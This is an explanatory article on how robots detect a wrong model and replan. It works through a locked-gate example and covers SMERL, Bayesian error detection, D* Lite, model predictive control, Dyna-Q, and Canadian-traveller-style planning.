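A discriminator could still tell the two policies apart at every stop before the bridge, so training would reward them as very different. The planner can check for this problem by using the visit frequencies to find transitions that every stored policy uses. Any such transition is a weakness of the whole repertoire, and the planner should look for a policy that avoids it, even if that policy performs worse in the model.

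**Trials that the robot can't undo.** The calculation that allowed a blockage probability of up to 1/3 relied on someone carrying the robot back to the start. If a failed attempt on the short route instead wrecks the robot, with a penalty of 100, the robot can't use the long route it has stored. The limit is then 1/48 again.

The experiments with repertoires avoid this difficulty. SMERL's policies each start a new episode, the backups of Zuo and colleagues start from a fresh simulation, and the agent of Xu and colleagues returns to a saved state of the environment. A real robot that has driven off a ledge can't do any of these. It needs either evidence about the change before it commits to a policy, such as a camera image of the closed gate, or a first policy that is safe to try.

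Some changes call for a policy that used to be poor. If a robot loses the use of one leg, the best way to move may be a hop that would have been slow and clumsy before. A method that stores only policies within 10% of the original best return would reject it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. As they increased the force on the walker's joint, the best policy for the new conditions became worse in the original world, and SMERL's performance fell. They expect SMERL to work best when a change affects only a few nearby states and another path is almost as good.

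A wider margin lets in more of these policies, but also many that will never be useful. An archive is less strict, because it keeps the best policy in each cell even if it is poor overall. Zuo and colleagues note that earlier researchers used such archives to help damaged robots adapt quickly. But this works only if the archive already contains a suitable policy. At a force of 900, all five of SMERL's cheetah policies scored below −1,200, so the only remedy would have been to compute a new one.

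## How to detect a wrong model and plan again

A robot that can compute a new policy as it goes doesn't need a stored alternative, but it has to detect that its model is wrong. Before each move it uses the model to predict the next state, and after the move it compares the prediction with what happened. If the two differ, it has to decide whether chance or a model error explains the difference. If the model is wrong, the robot corrects it and plans again from its current state.

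When the gate is locked, the robot makes 2 moves to S2 and pushes once. The nominal model assigns probability zero to a failed push, so one failure proves the model wrong. The robot removes the move through the gate from its model and runs value iteration again. The new policy takes the robot 2 moves back to the start and 6 along the long route, so it reaches the goal in 2 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 11 moves.

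If the gate is locked with probability b, the short route now has an expected cost of

4(1 − b) + 11b = 4 + 7b,

which is below the long route's 6 as long as b is less than 2/7, or about 29%. For a policy that can't adapt, the limit was 2.1%.

Noticing the lock earlier raises the limit further. If the gate is locked, a robot that can see it from S1 turns back after one move and needs 8 moves in total, so the short route is the better first choice up to b = 1/2. A robot that can see the gate from the start always picks the correct route.

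### Chance or model error

A failed push proves nothing if the gate often sticks. Suppose each push normally works with probability 1/2, but there is a 5% chance that the gate is locked for the whole attempt. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is locked after k failed pushes is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^k).

| Failed pushes | Chance that the gate is locked | Chance that the next push works |
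|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 48% |
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 17% | 41% |
| 3 | 30% | 35% |
| 4 | 46% | 27% |
| 5 | 63% | 19% |
| 6 | 77% | 11% |

From S2, the way back and round takes 8 moves. Another push costs 1 move and, if it works, leaves the robot 1 move from the goal instead of 8, which saves 7. The push is therefore worth making as long as its chance of success is above 1/7, or about 14%. The robot should turn back after the sixth failure, and if the gate is locked it needs 16 moves in total. (Looking further ahead doesn't change this, because the chance of success only falls with each failure.)

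Turning back too soon also wastes moves. If the gate sticks but is never locked, a robot that gives up after one failed push needs 4 moves half the time and 11 the other half, an average of 7.5. A robot that keeps pushing averages 5. Replanning on such weak evidence is worse here than never replanning or always taking the long route.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of moves. If a test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly signaling a model error on each move, a robot that makes 100 moves has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

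### How much weight to give new evidence

Once the robot decides that its model is wrong, it has to choose how much of the old data to keep. Suppose the gate opened on all of the last 900 pushes, and then the hinge rusts and q falls to 1/4. The robot should switch to the long route, since the two routes tie at q = 1/3. But if it estimates q from all its data, the estimate typically takes another 7,200 pushes to fall to 1/3. That is about 1,800 runs, each taking on average one move more than necessary.

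An estimate from only the last 20 pushes reacts within a few runs, but it is noisier. For a gate with q = 1/2, where the short route is still right, the estimate would fall below 1/3 about 6% of the time.

In *Planning and Resilient Execution of Policies For Manipulation in Contact*, Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson (2017) turned this choice into a single number, A. Their robots have imprecise motors but can touch obstacles without damage. In the main tests, the planner simulates each action 24 times with random motor errors and groups similar end positions. It uses the share of simulations in each group as the probability of that outcome. During the run, the program checks which group the robot's real position belongs to and counts that one real outcome as A simulated outcomes.

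Suppose all 24 simulations of an action ended in the same place, but the robot ends up somewhere else. If this real outcome counts as much as A simulated ones, the estimated probability of the predicted outcome falls to 24/(24 + A). That is 96% for A = 1, so the robot would try the same action again, but under 5% for A = 500, the value in the test with an obstacle. Such a high value makes the robot adapt quickly, but it also means one unlucky move can nearly rule out a good action.

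If the real position fits none of the groups, the program adds it to the policy as a new state, and the robot first tries to return to its previous position. After each update, the program recomputes the best path from every state. It stops if the estimated chance of reaching the goal falls below a threshold, which was 51% in the tests.

### A test with a blocked passage

Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson tested this on a simulated L-shaped robot that moves in a plane with three passages between the start and the goal. They generated 30 policies and ran each 8 times. Then they blocked the passage on each policy's preferred path and repeated the runs.

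| Environment | Success rate | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97% | 15.4 |
| Preferred passage blocked | 73% | 26.7 |

The robot usually recovered, but Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson point out that the path it switches to may be less likely to succeed than the original one.

The paper doesn't report how a policy without adaptation did in the blocked environment. Such a policy would presumably have got stuck most of the time, but the test doesn't measure how much adaptation helped. The original plan also helped the robot. The planner keeps looking for other paths after it finds the first, and the example policy in the paper already contained paths through all three passages. The test therefore partly measures how well the robot switches between stored paths.

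In another simulation, a robot arm reached into a confined space. Policies from a planner that ignored motor errors succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 79% for a planner that modelled them. Correcting the policy during the run may have partly compensated for ignoring those errors. The difference could be due to chance, because there were only 10 policies of each kind and their results varied widely.

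### Repairing a shortest path

*D\* Lite* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) notes that planning again from scratch after each surprise can take minutes on large terrains, while the robot stands idle. Most of that work is unnecessary, because a single obstacle leaves most distances to the goal unchanged.

The D* Lite algorithm guides a robot across a grid it doesn't know in advance. The robot can see which of the eight cells around it are free. It assumes every cell it hasn't seen is free, follows a shortest path to the goal, and replans when it finds the path blocked.

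For each cell, D* Lite stores an estimate of the distance to the goal. It also stores the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for that cell, which is the smallest sum of a move's length and the next cell's estimate. If the two numbers are equal, the cell needs no work. A new obstacle makes them differ in the cells next to it, and the algorithm puts these cells in a queue. It first processes the cells that could lie on the shortest path from the robot to the goal, and adds any neighbours that a correction affects to the queue. It stops once it has found the robot's shortest path.

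When the gate in the two-route example turns out to be locked, only three of the nine distances change: from 2 to 8 at S2, from 3 to 7 at S1, and from 4 to 6 at the start. If a distance estimate has become too low, D* Lite first sets it to infinity. Otherwise the estimates for S1 and S2 could each be based on a path through the other state, and both would rise gradually over several rounds.

Koenig and Likhachev prove that D* Lite handles each cell at most twice per replanning and finds a shortest path in the corrected map. In random grids of up to 40 by 40 cells, they compared it with a version that started every search from scratch and one that searched in all directions. D* Lite handled fewer cells than both, in some cases by more than a factor of seven. According to *Fast Replanning*, a project page from Koenig's IDM Lab, developers have used variants of the method or ideas from it on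 a Mars rover and on the winning car in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles.

D* Lite works best for obstacles that the robot can see directly. It assigns each move a cost but no probability, so it cannot distinguish a locked gate from one that sticks.

### Replanning at every step

Model predictive control plans again at every step, even when nothing unexpected has happened. The planner uses the model to find the best sequence of H actions, carries out only the first, observes the new state and repeats the process. Each plan starts from the robot's real position, so prediction errors build up over at most H steps. If the floor is slippery and the robot lands on L1 instead of S1, the next plan starts from L1.

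However, replanning alone does not correct the model. If the locked gate is still open in a robot's model, the robot makes the same plan before every move and pushes the gate 98 times.

Even with a corrected model, a short horizon can keep the robot at the gate. The goal is 8 moves from S2 by the long route, so with H = 7 no sequence reaches it and they all cost 7. To avoid this, planners usually add an estimate of the remaining cost at the end of each sequence. But if those estimates still come from the model with the open gate, S2 counts as only 2 moves from the goal. Staying at S2 then looks at least as good as leaving unless the robot plans 7 or more moves ahead. The estimates must therefore be updated to match the corrected model, as D* Lite does for shortest paths.

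### Learning the model while acting

The robot may have no reliable model to begin with. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) introduced Dyna, a class of programs that learn a model from experience and plan with it while they act. In Dyna-Q, the version based on Q-learning, the program uses each real move to update its estimate of that action's value and stores the outcome in its model. It then makes simulated moves. For each one, it picks a state and an action it has tried before, looks up the stored outcome, and updates the value as if the move had just happened.

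After a failed push at the gate, the stored outcome changes from S3 to S2. The simulated moves then gradually update the value estimates, working back through S1 to the start.

Sutton and Barto's textbook tests Dyna-Q, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, in two mazes that change during the run. In the blocking maze, a short path to the goal is open for the first 1,000 steps. Then it closes, and a longer path opens at the other end of the wall. Dyna-Q earns no reward for a while because it keeps trying to go through the old gap, but it eventually finds the new path.

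In the shortcut maze, only a long path is open for the first 3,000 steps. Then a shorter one opens, and the long one stays open. Dyna-Q never finds the shortcut. The long path still works as the model predicts, so the program detects no mismatch. It makes some moves at random, but it would need many in the right direction to reach the new gap. More planning makes the discovery even less likely, because the model still has a wall there.

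Comparing predictions with outcomes tests only the moves that a robot makes, so the robot finds a blockage by running into it but can miss an improvement indefinitely. To encourage the robot to try actions that it hasn't tried recently, Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward in simulated moves, where τ is the number of steps since the robot last tried that action in that state, and κ scales the bonus. The bonus grows until the robot tries the action again.

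Dyna-Q+ finds the shortcut and gets past the blockage sooner. It is ahead in the blocking maze even before the path closes in the graphs reproduced in *Worksheet 9* (2019), a set of university exercises, probably because the bonus also helps it find the first path. John Weatherwax repeated the blocking experiment with 0, 5 and 50 simulated moves per real one, and Dyna-Q+ got round the blockage faster in every case. It also collected more reward in Weatherwax's version of the shortcut maze.

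How often the robot should check depends on how long it will use the answer. Suppose it has been taking the long route because the gate was locked, and someone may have since unlocked the gate permanently. A check adds 5 moves if the gate is still locked, and otherwise saves 2 moves on this run and every later one. With n runs left, counting this one, checking reduces the expected number of moves if the chance that the gate is open exceeds 5/(2n + 5). This threshold is 71% for a single run, 20% for ten runs and 2.4% for a hundred.

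### Planning for possible blockages

D* Lite treats unseen cells as free, no matter how likely they are to be blocked. If the gate is locked 90% of the time, a robot that treats it as open at the start of every run still tries the short route first, and needs 10.3 moves on average instead of 6.

A planner who knows the probability that each edge is blocked can take it into account before setting out. This is the stochastic version of the Canadian traveller problem, which *LAMP* (Tsang, Walker and colleagues, 2020) describes as finding the best way across a graph in which some edges are blocked, when the traveller learns whether an edge is blocked only on reaching one end of it. Comparing 4 + 7b with 6 solves the problem for a single uncertain edge.

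With more edges, the best next move depends on everything the robot has found out so far. Each uncertain edge may be known to be open, known to be blocked, or still unknown, so 20 such edges give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states of knowledge for every position of the robot. The stochastic problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all the problems in NP.

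Planners usually treat blockages as independent, but one closed door may be a sign that another is closed too. Tsang and colleagues give the example of a building where the right door is always closed when the left one is. Each time an optimistic robot finds the left door closed, it heads for the right one and has to turn back.

Their program stores the maps from earlier runs and estimates how common each one is. It uses these estimates to decide where to look first, and switches to optimistic replanning if the building matches no stored map. They report travel times 10% to 40% lower than with the best earlier methods, in simulations and with a real robot.

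In the two-route example, suppose a light at the start is on exactly when the gate is locked. Once the robot has learned this, it no longer walks to a locked gate, so its average number of moves falls from 4 + 7b to 4 + 2b. At b = 1/4, the average falls from 5.75 to 4.5.

Zhou and Ceyhan (2025), in *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields*, apply the same idea to obstacles such as suspected mines. Each one is either real or a false alarm. The robot has a noisy sensor with a limited range, and can accept a penalty to find out for certain whether an obstacle next to it is real. In their model, nearby obstacles tend to have the same status, so a reading from one also changes the probability that its neighbours are real, including those out of range.

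Taking the correlation between obstacles into account can't raise the lowest achievable expected cost, because a planner who knows how the obstacles are related can always ignore this knowledge and use any policy based on the separate probabilities. This proof assumes that the correlations in the planner's model are right. Incorrect correlations are another form of model misspecification.

One method first learns a policy from simulated obstacle fields. During the run, it compares the available next steps by simulating how that policy would continue from each. It updates the obstacle probabilities and the policy as readings come in. In one example with 40 suspected obstacles, its path had a cost of 46.21, compared with 90.36 with correlations and 120.43 without for a simpler rule that adds a penalty for risky obstacles.

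That result comes from a single map, but the method also had lower average costs in most of the wider tests, which used 500 runs per setting. Its advantage was largest with many obstacles and poor sensors, and simpler methods did about as well when the sensors were very accurate. With 60 obstacles, however, the most accurate version needed an average of 557 seconds of computing during each crossing, while the penalty rules needed less than half a second. Zhou and Ceyhan also assume that obstacles don't change during the crossing, so their planner only learns about a fixed world.

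### When replanning fails

**The robot can't undo its first mistake.** The 11-move path, like a second attempt with a stored policy, works only if the robot can go back. If a door at S1 locks behind it, a correct diagnosis at the gate doesn't help. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson reduce this danger by simulating how likely the robot is to be able to reverse each action in the plan. A planner can then prefer routes that let the robot go back. Exploration bonuses make the problem worse, because a robot beside a cliff may eventually step off to check whether the result has changed.

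**There is no time to compute.** If replanning takes as long as k moves, and that time counts, a trip that meets the locked gate takes 11 + k moves and the break-even chance falls to 2/(7 + k). For k = 50, it is 3.5%. A robot about to hit something may have no time to replan, in which case it needs a stored policy or a safe default action such as braking, though stopping is a poor default for an aircraft.

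**The failure can go unnoticed.** If the robot tracks its position by counting wheel turns, and the wheels spin at the locked gate, it will wrongly record that it has reached S3. This matches the model's wrong prediction, so the robot detects no error. A robot that compares only states, and not costs, will also miss a gate toll missing from the model. Slow changes are hard to detect too, because each outcome on its own looks like ordinary bad luck.

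**The model can't represent the change.** No single probability q describes a gate that stays shut for whole days, so correcting q doesn't help. If half of 100 pushes have succeeded, one more failure lowers the estimate of q only from 50% to 49.5%, and the robot pushes again. A planner that gives each of two doors its own independent probability can estimate both probabilities correctly and still send the robot from one closed door to the other.
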